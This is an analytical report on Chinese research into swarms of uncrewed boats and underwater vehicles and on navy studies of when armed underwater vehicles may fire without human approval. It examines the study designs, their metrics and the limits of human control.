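The simplest remedy is to correct more slowly. Cutting the gain from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the limit for the four vehicles to 19.6 seconds, enough for 15 km, but it also loosens the formation. If a current pushes one vehicle at 0.2 m/s relative to the others, the vehicle stays permanently 2.5 m out of place instead of 1 m. That hardly matters when vehicles are 15 km apart. Slow corrections are a bigger problem when the group has to turn quickly or follow a target that does.

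A vehicle can also wait to transmit until its neighbours' prediction of its position is wrong by more than a set amount, which it checks by running the same prediction itself. With a threshold of 20 m and an error that grows by 0.1 m/s, it would report every 200 seconds. Sending fewer messages saves battery power and gives an enemy fewer signals to detect. But a submerged vehicle that doesn't know it has drifted won't send a correction, and its neighbours can't tell whether a silent vehicle is on course or has sunk. Occasional routine messages would help them tell the difference.

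How often vehicles need to exchange messages depends on how fast they move. *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* (2026) describes a simulation in which underwater vehicles divide sampling locations among themselves. Each vehicle broadcasts to all others within 3.5 km, with long gaps between messages, and no vehicle confirms receipt or resends a lost message. The method still works because the vehicles travel at no more than 1 m/s and settle their choices before their positions change much.

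Between messages, a vehicle can predict where its neighbours are, usually by assuming that they hold their speed and course. If a neighbour moving at 1 m/s turns 90 degrees just after reporting, the prediction is 14 m out after 10 seconds, and for a boat at 35 knots the error is about 255 m. Software can allow for this by giving less weight to old reports. In *Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (2026), the rating of a link falls with distance and the chance of losing a message, and falls exponentially with the age of the information. If the time constant for ageing were 20 seconds, a report 10 seconds old would keep 61% of its weight, and one a minute old would keep 5%.

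Local sensing can also replace some of the messages, as the cameras may have done in the Xi'an pool. *Cooperative Circumnavigation for Multiple Unmanned Surface Vehicles Without External Localization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed at Sun Yat-sen University for boats to circle a moving target without satellite positioning. Each boat measures its distance to the others by short-range radio and the direction of the target with a sensor such as a camera. It also tracks its own movement and shares that information with the others.

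A boat that knows only its distance to a neighbour has to move to work out the neighbour's direction. Suppose a boat travels 10 m and its distance to a stationary neighbour falls from 100 m to 92 m. By the cosine rule, the neighbour is now about 72 m ahead and 57 m to one side. The boat has to move in another direction to find out which side. Liu and colleagues therefore designed the circling so that the boats keep moving relative to one another in a way that keeps these estimates accurate.

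They tested the method only in simulation, where it kept the boats evenly spaced around the target. Boats that lose sight of the target hold their places relative to the others, as long as at least one boat can still see it. The method assumes that every boat can exchange information with every other, which jamming could prevent. The model of the boats' movement also has no term for wind, waves or currents. People choose the radius of the circle, and someone has to designate the target, but the paper mentions no operator after that.

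Sensors also have trouble at sea. Cai and Li show a radar picture mostly filled with clutter and land echoes, and a laser scan obscured by waves from the boat's own movement. A boat that switches to its own sensors after losing its links may get wrong information in place of late information.

### Four boats on a pond in Hangzhou

Simulations outnumber trials partly because of cost. In *MMUSV-Sim*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) write that coordinated sea trials are expensive and data from several boats at once are scarce, so they built a simulator to produce such data. It has generated 14,385 scenes for teaching boats to combine what they see.

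In *Privacy-Preserving Formation Control for Networked Underactuated USVs*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from Dalian University of Technology, used four twin-hulled boats on an outdoor pond in Hangzhou. Each boat was 1 m long, weighed 60 kg and had two thrusters. The boats used satellite positioning accurate to within centimetres and communicated directly with one another over 4G.

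Each boat estimated where the centre of the group was, shared that estimate with its neighbours instead of its own position, and adjusted it until all four boats agreed, using a more elaborate version of the agreement rule above. It then steered to its assigned place relative to the centre. The aim was secrecy, because somebody who intercepts the messages cannot work out from them where a particular boat is. An enemy with a direction finder could still locate a boat by tracing its transmissions.

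The boats started at rest, no more than about 60 m apart, and moved into a four-sided formation. The published tracks cover 54 seconds. In another run, the boats changed from one parallelogram formation to another. The team found that the boats followed their planned tracks closely. It did not test a rival controller on the same pond, so readers can't tell how much better the method is than ordinary position sharing.

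The test is good evidence that four real boats can form up without a central computer, but much weaker evidence that they could do so on the open sea. Radio delay over 60 m is negligible, and Zhao and colleagues did not cut or jam the links. They also left out collision avoidance, choosing routes that kept the boats a safe distance apart. They name moving obstacles and intermittent communication as future work, and both are among the main difficulties described in the reviews.

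People set the formation in advance by giving each boat its offset from the centre, and the boats then kept to it themselves. An operator could also intervene easily, since changing the formation takes only two new numbers per boat. Zhao and colleagues do not describe a stop command, though there may well have been one, because a team testing 60 kg boats on a pond would want to be able to switch them off.

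Underwater tests with real vehicles tend to be simpler. *Design and Implementation of a Peer-to-Peer Communication, Modular and Decentral YellowCube UUV* (2025) describes how Guangdong Ocean University tested one modular vehicle in a tank and at sea to check whether its modules could exchange data without a central controller. The modules worked smoothly in the tank, where an operator controlled the vehicle throughout. Messages sent over the vehicle's power lines occasionally lagged, especially when the thrusters ran at full power, but data sent over the camera's optical fibre did not. A swarm's software may therefore have to handle late data within a vehicle as well as between vehicles.

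Some tests of underwater vehicles avoid the acoustic problem. In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026), a single vehicle ran no deeper than 30 cm in a calm lake with full 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi coverage. The researchers removed its lower rudder, and the software planned a new route with a turning radius of 12 m instead of 4 m, at 1 knot instead of 2. Such damage also matters to a swarm, because a vehicle that can no longer turn tightly needs a different place in the formation.

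### A submarine and two vehicles in a wargame

MoZi is a Chinese computer wargame in which researchers can train software on simulated battles. Yin (2024) used MoZi to study how underwater vessels can move into position together, training a mother submarine and two underwater vehicles attached to it by cable. Yin works at the China Ship Development and Design Center, the Wuhan institute that also took part in the 2021 review.

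The software had to bring the submarine to a suitable position relative to an enemy vessel while keeping it in a triangle with the two vehicles. It learned by trial and error, gaining points for progress and losing them for unsafe moves. During training it could use information from all three vessels, and afterwards each vessel used its own part of the trained software. A separate database supplied fixed rules, such as cable length and the minimum safe distance between vessels. Keeping these rules separate makes the software easier to check, because an engineer can read a distance limit more easily than a neural network.

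Yin shows one set of tracks from early in training and one from later, when the three vessels had learned to form the triangle. The study gives no success rate and does not compare the method with another algorithm. It also leaves out depth, so the vessels move on a flat plane.

The simulation provided the enemy's position, course and speed, which a real submarine would have to estimate from sonar. Yin acknowledges that underwater links and sensing are both weak, and says the platform still needs better models of the water, the seabed and the sensors, as well as a more intelligent opponent. The study shows that the pieces of software work together, but it cannot show that the vessels would reach the right place at sea.

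Yin's decision flow has no step where a person approves a target or recalls the vehicles. But the flow ends when the submarine is in position, so it does not cover the decision to fire, which navy researchers study separately. Yin also describes the software as assisting analysis. If the mother submarine had a crew, they could accept or reject the software's suggestions and use the cable to redirect the vehicles.

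### Where people appear, and where they don't

| Study | Vehicles and setting | Links | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Four boats on a pond | 4G between boats | Sets the shape; no approval or recall described |
| YellowCube, 2025 | One underwater vehicle, in a tank and at sea | Wired links between its modules | Controls the vehicle in the tank |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated boats around a target | Every boat linked to every other | Sets the radius; does not appear afterwards |
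| Yin, 2024 | Simulated submarine and two vehicles | Cable | Sets the scenario and rules; does not appear in the decision flow |

A formation controller is one component of a vessel, and the same controller could run on a survey boat or an armed one. Its designers have no reason to discuss permission to fire, so the last column is not a list of weapons that work without people.

Zhao's and Liu's methods need no human input once they are running, so the boats could keep formation or go on circling a target after losing contact with their operator. They would have no technical reason to stop unless someone had programmed one in. Neither study tests how a person's order would reach the group partway through a run, or what the boats would do if only some of them received it.

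In *海上有人/无人协同系统及其关键技术综述* (a review of teams of crewed and uncrewed vessels), Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024) at Northwestern Polytechnical University list the contradiction between autonomy and controllability as one cause of the difficulties such teams face. A swarm that needs few messages is harder to jam, but its operators hear from it less often and have fewer opportunities to correct it.

The network that holds a swarm together could also carry a recall order. If the order has to pass through four links in a row, and each link delivers 90% of messages, it reaches the last vehicle 66% of the time. If every vehicle sends it three times and the losses are independent, that rises to 99.6%. Repeating a short order uses little of the network's capacity, even when the vehicles communicate by sound, so a designer could make recall much more dependable this way, at least while the vehicles remain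 in range of one another and somebody can reach the first of them.

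## Navy studies of when an underwater vehicle may fire

Yin's wargame ends once the submarine is in position, before anyone has to decide whether to fire. In a 2023 article, Ma and colleagues at the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao describe three missions for uncrewed vehicles armed with torpedoes and argue that the vehicles must decide for themselves whether to attack. They also warn that giving a weapon system this authority is "a very serious matter" (非常严肃的事情).

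The article is research by navy staff, not a rule in force. A defence innovation programme paid for the work, and the sponsors of the Journal of Unmanned Undersea Systems include China State Shipbuilding Corporation, according to the journal's *Submission Templates* page. Ma Liang, a professor who studies underwater launch technology, and colleagues submitted the manuscript in January 2022. The journal accepted it 14 months later, so its account of machine learning is older than the publication date suggests. They offer it as a reference for future research and equipment development.

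The US Naval War College published an English translation as *Discussion on the Requirements and Methods of Intelligent Decision-Making in Torpedo Attacks* (2024). Christopher Sharman, who directs the college's China Maritime Studies Institute, wrote that the authors' positions suggest they "may be familiar with the latest PLA research". That is a reasonable inference, but it does not show that they have authority over weapons. Sharman called the navy's own newspaper "authoritative" when he introduced two of its articles, but he did not use that word for this paper.

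### Three missions and who gives the order

All three missions mainly target submarines. The first takes place near an enemy port, in waters that are hard for crewed vessels to reach. A mixed group of vehicles travels there along a planned route, and the scouts go ahead to look for submarines leaving port. The scouts report to a command vehicle or a command centre ashore. The other vehicles then attack on instructions from either one, which they receive by sound or by coming up quietly to use a satellite.

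The instruction to attack can come from either the shore centre or the command vehicle. At the shore centre, an officer could look at the report and decide. If the command vehicle sends the instruction, a machine gives the immediate order to attack. Ma and colleagues do not specify whether the vehicle needs a person's approval first or can give the order under permission granted before the mission.

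In the second mission, a mother submarine places vehicles along a channel that enemy submarines are likely to use, and they wait or search there. A vehicle that finds a target "can attack autonomously on orders" (可听令自主攻击). The Chinese phrase does not make clear whether someone orders the attack on that target or has ordered the vehicle in advance to attack whatever it finds. The vehicle can also send information about the target to the mother submarine or other underwater forces so that they can attack. This is the only arrangement in the three missions in which a crew at sea might make the final decision, though the "other forces" could also be unmanned.

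The third mission is guarding home waters. Vehicles patrol for long periods around ports and channels, working with fixed listening devices to detect submarines and foreign underwater vehicles. They "strike or effectively delay" what they find. Ma and colleagues do not say who gives the order.

That omission is odd because a human decision should be easiest to arrange close to home. Navies often connect fixed listening devices to shore by cable, and a relay buoy near a Chinese port would be fairly safe. Home waters also contain the most Chinese submarines, fishing boats and merchant ships, so a mistake there would be especially harmful to China. The article describes the guard as routine (常态化) and does not limit it to wartime. The name may be missing only because the description is one paragraph long, but it would be unwise to assume that a person approves each attack.

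| Mission | Who gives the order to attack | Where a person could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Strike near an enemy port | A command vehicle or a shore command centre | At the shore centre, if it gives the order |
| Ambush in a channel | Not named; the vehicle attacks "on orders" | At the last surfacing, or aboard the mother submarine if the vehicle only reports the target |
| Guard of home waters | Not named | Before the patrol, and perhaps from shore during it |

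### Why the vehicle has to decide

On a crewed submarine, the commander watches the target during the approach and keeps adjusting course and speed with help from the command system. Ma and colleagues argue that an unmanned vehicle cannot rely on a person to do this because underwater links are so poor, so its own software must respond when the target turns or changes speed.

This is convincing for steering, although the main obstacle is range rather than delay. Over a 15 km acoustic link, a question and its answer take about 20 seconds. A submarine making 10 knots moves only about 100 m in that time, which a person could cope with. But in the strike near an enemy port, the person may be hundreds of kilometres away, beyond any ordinary acoustic link. To keep a satellite connection, the vehicle would have to stay near the surface throughout the approach, and would lose much of the benefit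 of being under water.

A vehicle that has to steer itself does not necessarily have to decide for itself whether to fire. Steering it remotely requires a stream of corrections, while asking permission to fire takes one short message in each direction. Suppose a vehicle can hear a submarine 5 nautical miles away, and the submarine passes straight over it at 8 knots. The submarine stays within hearing for 75 minutes. If the vehicle needs 20 minutes to come up, describe the contact and receive an answer, it has time to ask. It might lose the contact while doing so, or the submarine might notice it, but a navy could choose to accept those risks.

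Another part of the article makes that choice look more feasible. A crewed submarine close to a dangerous target may have to shoot before it has a good estimate of the target's movement. Ma and colleagues point out that an unmanned vehicle is relatively cheap and puts no crew at risk, so it seldom faces that pressure and can usually prepare properly. Sharman reads the same passages as a possible willingness to take more risks with unmanned vehicles.

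Yet the article later calls for very fast decisions, because a surprise attack depends on speed. The two positions are compatible, since the vehicle may be in little danger while its target is about to leave. But the case for excluding a person from the firing decision then depends on the risk that the target will escape, not the risk of losing the vehicle. A commander might well accept letting a submarine escape in peacetime, or in a channel full of merchant ships, but not in the middle of a war.

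According to Ma and colleagues, wire-guided torpedoes are difficult for an unmanned vehicle to use with current technology, because the vehicle is smaller than a crewed submarine and has weaker sensors. They therefore recommend torpedoes that find the target by sound on their own. With such a torpedo, a person can stop the attack only before launch.

### A very serious matter

Ma and colleagues take the distinction between a person "in" and "on" the loop from Su Jintao's 2017 article *Research on weapon control of unmanned combat undersea system*, published in the Chinese journal *Ship Science and Technology*. (Their English reference misspells "Su" as "Sun".) Chinese specialists in underwater weapons were therefore using these terms more than five years before the Qingdao article appeared.

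The citation to Su comes directly after the definition of "on the loop", in which the machine releases the weapon and the commander only monitors. The next two sentences have no citation and are presumably the group's own view. Ma and colleagues there compare both modes with a crewed vessel, which has "a person on the scene" (人在现场), and conclude that both leave people with very limited control over the weapon's release. The warning about handing over authority follows from this conclusion.

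The paper does not regard "in the loop" as strong human control. The commander can intervene in the release "as the situation requires", but with a poor link may not know what the situation requires. A reader who finds "human in the loop" in a Chinese specification still needs to know how often the vehicle is in contact and what it does when nobody answers.

Ma and colleagues respond to limited human control by trying to make the machine's decisions accurate and trustworthy. A navy could also invest in relays so that people hear from the vehicle more often, confine attacks to a small area, make permission to attack expire after a few hours, or use vehicles only to find submarines for crewed vessels to attack. Ma and colleagues mention the last option in the ambush mission, but not as a solution to the problem of trust.

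There is a good argument for letting the vehicle decide when to fire. A better communications link can still fail, and a narrow mission gives up much of the value of a vehicle that can stay at sea for weeks. Requiring a human decision could even make attacks less accurate if the software made fewer mistakes than a tired crew with the same sonar data. But that argument needs evidence about mistakes, and the article sets no acceptable error rate and proposes no test that a vehicle must pass before it is allowed to fire.

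The proposed software may also be harder to trust. Ma and colleagues want to train it largely on computer simulations, with a small amount of data from trials, and to let it keep learning in use. Engineers can test the software before it leaves port, but if it changes during the mission, the version that decides to fire will differ somewhat from the one they tested. Ma and colleagues write that machine learning handles pattern recognition fairly well but is not ready for engineering use in logical reasoning, and they recommend combining it with simulation and older optimisation methods.

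### How old an authorisation can be

Permission to attack becomes less reliable as the situation changes. For a vehicle or ship moving in a straight line, the distance from its position at the last contact is

distance = speed × time since contact.

Suppose an underwater vehicle travels at 4 knots and contacts its commander every 12 hours. Just before the next contact, it can be 48 nautical miles from where the commander last authorised it to attack. A merchant ship making 14 knots can travel 168 nautical miles in those 12 hours. Any such ship that was within 168 nautical miles of the vehicle's current position at the last contact, an area about the size of Italy, could now be next to the vehicle. The commander may have checked the local traffic carefully and still have had no reason to consider that ship.

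These figures are for the end of the 12-hour interval. At a random moment the permission is six hours old on average, which halves both distances. That doesn't help much in a busy channel. If the vehicle can hear merchant ships within 5 nautical miles, a ship passing overhead at 14 knots is in range for about 43 minutes. Nearly 17 such periods fit into 12 hours, so almost all the traffic will have changed several times before the vehicle next reports.

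A commander can deal with some of this in advance. The vehicle's own movement is the easiest part, because the commander can forbid attacks outside a set boundary, and a vehicle waiting in ambush may hardly move anyway. A description of how a particular type of submarine sounds also stays useful for much longer than 12 hours. But a boundary won't keep other ships out, and if two governments agree to a ceasefire an hour after the last contact with the vehicle, the vehicle may not receive the news for another 11 hours.

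More frequent contact shortens these distances. With a contact every two hours, the vehicle can move at most 8 nautical miles between contacts and the merchant ship 28. But if the vehicle has to surface for each contact, it must do so 12 times a day instead of twice, and each time gives an enemy another chance to find it. The breadth of the vehicle's authority should therefore be decided together with the quality of its link. A navy that wants its vehicles to stay hidden has to accept older permissions, but it can compensate by making them narrower.

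A command vehicle 5 km from an armed vehicle can send it an instruction by sound in a little over three seconds, but the command vehicle's own last contact with a person may have been 12 hours earlier. The instruction can therefore look new when the human decision behind it is old. Anyone investigating a mistaken attack would need to know both when the instruction arrived and when the command vehicle was last in contact with a person. The strike near an enemy port that Ma and colleagues describe allows this chain of command.

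### What the 98.7% measures

The Qingdao group has also built software for part of the firing decision. Guo Liqiang led the 2022 study, *An Unmanned Underwater Vehicle Torpedoes Attack Behavior Autonomous Decision-Making Method*, with Ma Liang among the co-authors. The team worked entirely on a computer, simulating 30,000 cases with different distances, speeds and equipment. For each case, the simulation estimated how often a torpedo would hit, allowing for random errors and the target's use of decoys. The researchers labelled the 4,024 cases where the estimate reached a set threshold "attack" and the other 25,976 "do not attack".

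The researchers added noise to the data to imitate sensor errors and used 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing. They compared ten standard machine-learning methods and then combined several of them. The best combination reached an AUC of 98.7%.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen "attack" case higher than a randomly chosen "do not attack" case. For example, if two "attack" cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three "do not attack" cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the "attack" case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

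AUC is useful because accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. A program that always answered "do not attack" would be right in 86.6% of the 30,000 cases without learning anything. Its AUC would be 50%, because it would give every case the same score.

A high AUC still leaves open how the software behaves when it has to answer yes or no. If the 9,000 test cases had the same mix as the full set, the published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

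| Rule | Correct answers | "Attack" cases found | Wrong "attack" answers in 9,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "do not attack" | 86.6% | None | 0 |
| Most accurate single method | 95.6% | 81.8% | About 180 |
| Best combination | 94.1% | 93.8% | About 460 |

The combination misses about 75 good opportunities, compared with about 220 for the single method. But it also recommends about 280 more shots that fall below the threshold, and such shots make up almost three in ten of its "attack" answers. That trade-off might suit a commander with plenty of torpedoes but not one with only two aboard. By choosing the combination, the researchers in effect favoured finding opportunities over avoiding poor shots.

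The benefit of combining methods is probably smaller than it appears from the AUC figures. The study gives AUCs from 79% to about 94% for the ten single methods and 98.7% for the best combination. For eight of the single methods, the AUC almost exactly matches the average of the share of "attack" cases found and the share of other cases correctly rejected. AUC takes that value when it is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. Calculated the same way, the best combination's AUC would be about 94%, barely higher than that of the best single method. The 98.7% may be correct, but it does not seem comparable with the other ten figures.

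A more important limit is that none of the software's eight inputs identifies the target. Three describe the target's distance, angle and speed, four describe the torpedo's performance, and one is the distance at which the target detects the torpedo. The software would give the same answer for a warship and a ferry with the same eight values. The 98.7% figure measures how well it predicts hits in the simulation and is no evidence that it can recognise an enemy.

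The simulated attack also begins after the vehicle has been ordered to attack a target. The 30,000-case study does not model how that target was chosen, whether by a person or a machine. The software's "do not attack" result means only that the shot would probably miss, so it cannot prevent an accurate shot at the wrong ship. If the order is mistaken, better software of this kind makes the vehicle more likely to sink the wrong ship.

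### The number a commander sets

A companion study published a month earlier, *Data-driven Autonomous Decision-making Method for the Effective Position of AUV Torpedo Attacks*, is clearer about the human role. In it, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2022) simulated attacks on surface ships. They write that an autonomous vehicle, unlike a crewed submarine, ship or aircraft, has no commander taking part in its decision. But a commander does set how likely the torpedo must be to detect the target before the software counts a firing position as good enough.

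With that threshold at 60%, about a third of the simulated positions qualified, compared with one in five at 70% and one in ten at 80%. A commander can therefore make the vehicle much more or less ready to shoot by changing the threshold before departure. This is a real human decision, but it concerns the quality of the shot, not whether the ship is a legitimate target.

The right threshold can also change after the vehicle has left. Guo and colleagues suggest a higher threshold when the success of the attack matters most, and a lower one if an enemy may have discovered the vehicle. The commander will often be out of contact at that point, so either the software lowers the threshold itself, which takes the decision away from the commander, or the vehicle keeps a threshold that no longer suits the situation.

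The surface-ship study also shows why the group wants machine learning. The full simulation took about four and a half minutes for a single case, long enough for a ship making 20 knots to travel 1.5 nautical miles. The trained software produced a result in less than two seconds. This speed is a reason to replace the slow calculation, and it would apply equally to software that advises a person.

Guo and colleagues then tried the software in six simulated sea areas with different sonar conditions and measurement errors. The AUC, which was above 99% in the original tests, fell as low as 92.4%, meaning that the software ranked about one pair in 13 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 160 before. The researchers reasonably conclude that the method copes with some change. But each area had only 50 cases, all from the same kind of simulation that had produced the training data, and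 a real sea would differ in ways the programmers had not thought of.

Both studies end with a similar caution that, in real combat, information about the enemy is hard to obtain, contains large errors and arrives late. The researchers plan to work on correcting and filling in incomplete observations. That would improve the estimate of where a target is going, but identifying the target is a separate problem. The 2010 Harbin trial avoided that problem because its organizers supplied the only target.

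### Work since 2023

Yang Jing and Liu Jian, who wrote the 2023 article with three others, have since worked on submarine defence. *A Semi-supervised Learning Method for Intelligent Decision Making of Submarine Maneuvering Evasion* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses machine learning to choose how a submarine should manoeuvre to escape. Its data come from three years of records of commanders practising and reviewing tactics at exercises. One set of cases includes full information about both sides, and another includes only what one side could see. Comparing the two can show how much the software depends on knowledge that a real submarine would lack.

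The evasion software gives people a different part in the decision because it can learn from what experienced commanders did, whereas the 2022 software learned from simulated torpedoes. Yang and colleagues designed the method to need fewer examples labelled by experts, who are scarce and whose time is expensive. A similar method could help with firing decisions if commanders marked the cases in which they would have held fire because they were unsure of the target. But success with evasion would not justify trusting software to fire, because a mistaken torpedo launch has very different consequences from a mistaken evasive turn.

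University researchers have also studied the attack itself. At Harbin Engineering University, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UUV攻防博弈的自适应攻击占位机动决策研究*, simulated an underwater vehicle that manoeuvres to the nearest attack position it can reach and adapts when the target changes course or speed. Ma and colleagues thought a person could not make such adjustments over a poor link during the approach. At Northwestern Polytechnical University, He, Chen and colleagues, in *Modelling and simulation of distributed target allocation based on improved NSGA-II*, address how several attacking vehicles should divide up targets. Their key measures of success are the quality of the solution and the time needed to compute it.

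A simulation can automatically score how vehicles position themselves, approach and divide up targets, so these problems suit this kind of research. It is harder to score whether a decision to fire can be trusted. A study of that would need recordings from real seas, test cases that include merchant ships, friendly submarines and decoys, and a count of how often the software chose to fire at the wrong target. Someone with authority in the navy would also have to decide how many such mistakes are acceptable, which a submarine academy cannot settle by experiment.

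## How Chinese military authors describe the human role at sea

A navy's political and military leaders have to decide how many mistaken attacks it should accept. China's defence ministry (2026) states a general principle in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (roughly, "people must lead the military use of AI and keep it under control"). On 11 March its spokesman, Jiang Bin, called for military AI to remain "led by people" (由人主导) and objected to letting algorithms hold "the power of life and death" (生杀大权). Jiang was answering a question about American forces' use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, so the statement is partly criticism of a rival.

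Chinese officers and military scholars who write about unmanned forces differ on how much a person still has to do once the fighting starts. "Led by people" could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that an officer sends out a swarm with orders to fight and hears the result a week later.

### Permission first, attack later

The navy's newspaper, *People's Navy* (*Renmin Haijun*), ran a series to teach its readers about "intelligent" warfare, in which AI does part of the sensing, deciding and fighting. In one article, translated by the US Naval War College as *Dominating the Battlefield*, Zhao Xiangang and Su Yanqin (2024) accept a very small human role during an attack. They write that older unmanned systems follow a fixed program or an operator's commands, adapt poorly, and can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets. Newer systems, they write, can search, identify, decide and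 act "without relying on rear control, based on operational authority given beforehand".

Their main argument is that valuable targets appear suddenly and may disappear before headquarters can answer a message and the machine can act on the reply. If a missile launcher is exposed for four minutes and headquarters needs five to answer, only a machine that already has permission can hit it. An unmanned system with long endurance can wait in the area until the target appears.

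Christopher Sharman, who introduced the translation, summarised this as "eliminating the need for command and control". That goes further than the article, in which Zhao and Su remove control during the attack, but somebody still has to grant the authority beforehand and can set its terms.

Neither of Zhao and Su's two main examples shows a machine using such authority. The first is the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. They call the MQ-9 Reaper drone used in the strike "semi-intelligent", but a crew flew it remotely, and people had chosen the target beforehand. The second is a hand-sized attack robot called "Killer Bee", which they say appeared at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017. Their description closely matches the fictional drone in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed at that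 meeting. If the film is their source, they have mistaken a fictional weapon for a real one.

The time argument is also weaker for much of the fighting at sea. In the earlier example, an underwater vehicle could hear a passing submarine for 75 minutes and needed about 20 to ask for permission. The argument is stronger for fast boats, or for a submarine that the vehicle hears only briefly.

Other military authors also expect people to have less time to intervene. South China Morning Post's *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat* describes a 2024 series by military researchers in Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper. They wrote that AI could in some cases make complex tactical decisions independently, and one foresaw "unmanned guerrilla warfare" at sea. In *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* (on the rise of unmanned forces), Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026) of the National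 Defense University predict that "discovery means destruction" (发现即摧毁) will become normal. Taken literally, that leaves no time for anyone to approve a shot, but it is a newspaper forecast about war on land, at sea and in the air, not a proposed rule for boats.

### People decide the war

In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the same navy series, Zhang Long (2024) rejects both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything. Zhang expects unmanned swarms and mixed human-machine units to become the main way of fighting. Zhang also expects some weapon systems to have no centre, or only a weak one, which will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". But Zhang insists that officers, soldiers and ordinary people still determine the outcome of a war, and that war still serves politics.

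Zhang's article is compatible with Zhao and Su's, though it sounds like a reply to them. Zhang is writing about why states fight and what makes them win, which is very different from deciding whether to launch a torpedo at a particular ship. A navy could agree with everything Zhang writes and still let an underwater vehicle fire on its own.

Zhang's warning that AI may lower the threshold for war matters more in practice. During a crisis, a government may want to show force without shooting. If one of its vehicles sinks a ship on authority given the week before, the government loses some control over whether to go to war, even though people set the vehicle's orders.

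Iida Masafumi (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveyed older Chinese writing in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (on how the PLA sees AI's effect on military affairs). The PLA authors he surveyed also expected people to move from the front to the rear, where they would set strategy and command campaigns, while unmanned systems did most of the fighting. They expected commanders and AI to complement each other in "human-machine joint decision-making" (人机协同决策).

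A campaign commander might decide to close a strait to enemy submarines. Judging whether a particular noise in the strait is an enemy submarine is a tactical decision, one level down. A person who keeps command of the campaign therefore still chooses the task and the area, but may no longer decide whether to fire.

### Crewed ships behind, unmanned vessels in front

Cheung and Au (2025) report in *PLA Insights from Ukraine’s Asymmetric USV Operations* that many Chinese authors want crewed and unmanned fleets to fight together. They quote one formula for joint operations, "manned fleets, unmanned fleets, and drones" (有人舰队+无人舰队+无人机). They credit it to a journal of the state missile maker CASIC, but the two articles in their footnote come from a marine engineering journal and a magazine called *Life and Disaster*. The idea is common in Chinese writing, so this discrepancy does little to weaken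 their broader point.

The data from such a fleet would overwhelm a human staff, so Ding Zhenguo and two other naval researchers, writing in *Ship Electronic Engineering* in February 2025, expect commanders to depend on "超脑化"辅助决策. Cheung and Au translate this as "'super-brain'-enabled decision-making". "Super-brain decision support" would be closer, because *fuzhu* (辅助) means "assist" and *fuzhu juece* is the usual Chinese term for decision support. In that translation, the software advises and the commander decides, though a commander with no time to check the advice will mostly accept it.

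*水声对抗 UUV关键性能与作战运用研究*, by Zhang Xiangyuan and Dong Xiaolong (2023) of the PLA Academy of Military Science, is a study of underwater vehicles that decoy and jam torpedoes. In the fleet layout they describe, command centres, troops and large ships withdraw beyond the reach of the enemy's long-range weapons, while unmanned vessels move into the enemy's coastal waters to scout, lay mines and attack. The large ships "control" (控制) these swarms from far away.

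That word implies more than the communications allow. If the ships stay 1,000 km back, a sound signal takes about 11 minutes to reach a submerged vehicle, if it arrives at all. The further a navy keeps its crews from danger, the more their control of underwater vehicles must rely on orders given in advance.

Zhang and Dong then describe an attack on a group of enemy unmanned vessels. Decoy vehicles form an outer ring around several homing weapons and take turns leading the group. If the leader is destroyed, another decoy replaces it. Near the enemy, the homing weapons dash forward and attack. The study includes no step at which a person approves the attack and no way to recall the weapons. These omissions are less serious if the weapons can tell an unmanned boat from a fishing boat, because the intended targets have no crews.

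The need for speed is a better reason to let software act without human approval when the swarm is defending a ship. Zhang and Dong write that a ship usually detects an incoming homing weapon only a few kilometres away and has a few minutes to respond. A torpedo at 50 knots covers 5 km in about three and a quarter minutes. Software that launches a decoy in that time protects the crew and is unlikely to kill anyone by mistake.

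Of the mixed fleets described in this section, the one favoured by Wei Dongxu, a military commentator for state television, depends most on satellite links. In Huanqiu's *美海军另起炉灶大力发展无人舰队 我们如何应对?* (2025), on how China should respond to the US Navy's unmanned fleet, Wei calls "unmanned plus crewed" (无人+有人) the winning formula for future naval war. Wei adds that unmanned ships reach their full value only with large, advanced satellite networks for communication and positioning. The article also describes an American test in June 2025 in which a small unmanned boat went out of control and capsized a tug.

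Recent journal articles also combine central command with local independence. *Review of Unmanned Swarm Operations Development for Maritime Battlefields* (2025), by Wang Kexiang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology and an armed police school, includes a command-and-control layer in its design for swarm warfare. *Core development trends and key technologies for the intelligentization of surface warships* (2026), from the Chinese Journal of Ship Research, pairs crewed-unmanned cooperation with "edge autonomy" (边缘自治), meaning that boats and drones at the edge of the network, far from headquarters, can make decisions locally.

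These ideas fit together well as engineering, since headquarters can assign tasks while the link works and the boats can continue on their own when it fails. But "edge autonomy" could describe a boat that holds its position, goes home or attacks after losing contact, and the extent of human control depends on which of these it does.

### What Chinese analysts learned from Ukraine

Ukraine lost nearly all its conventional navy early in the war with Russia, but its unmanned boats helped it regain control of the western Black Sea. In March 2024 a group of Magura V5 boats sank the Russian patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. The ship reportedly cost about $65 million and each boat less than $300,000. Cheung and Au quote a Chinese phrase for this approach, "countering the large and superior with the small and frugal" (以小博大,以廉制优).

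In a December 2024 article cited by Cheung and Au, Zhang Jiakui and colleagues estimated that about half of Ukraine's boat attacks had achieved significant results. That failure rate would be hard to accept with crews aboard, but it can be affordable with unmanned boats. If each attack used ten boats and half the attacks succeeded, each success would cost about $6 million, less than a tenth of the price of the *Sergei Kotov*.

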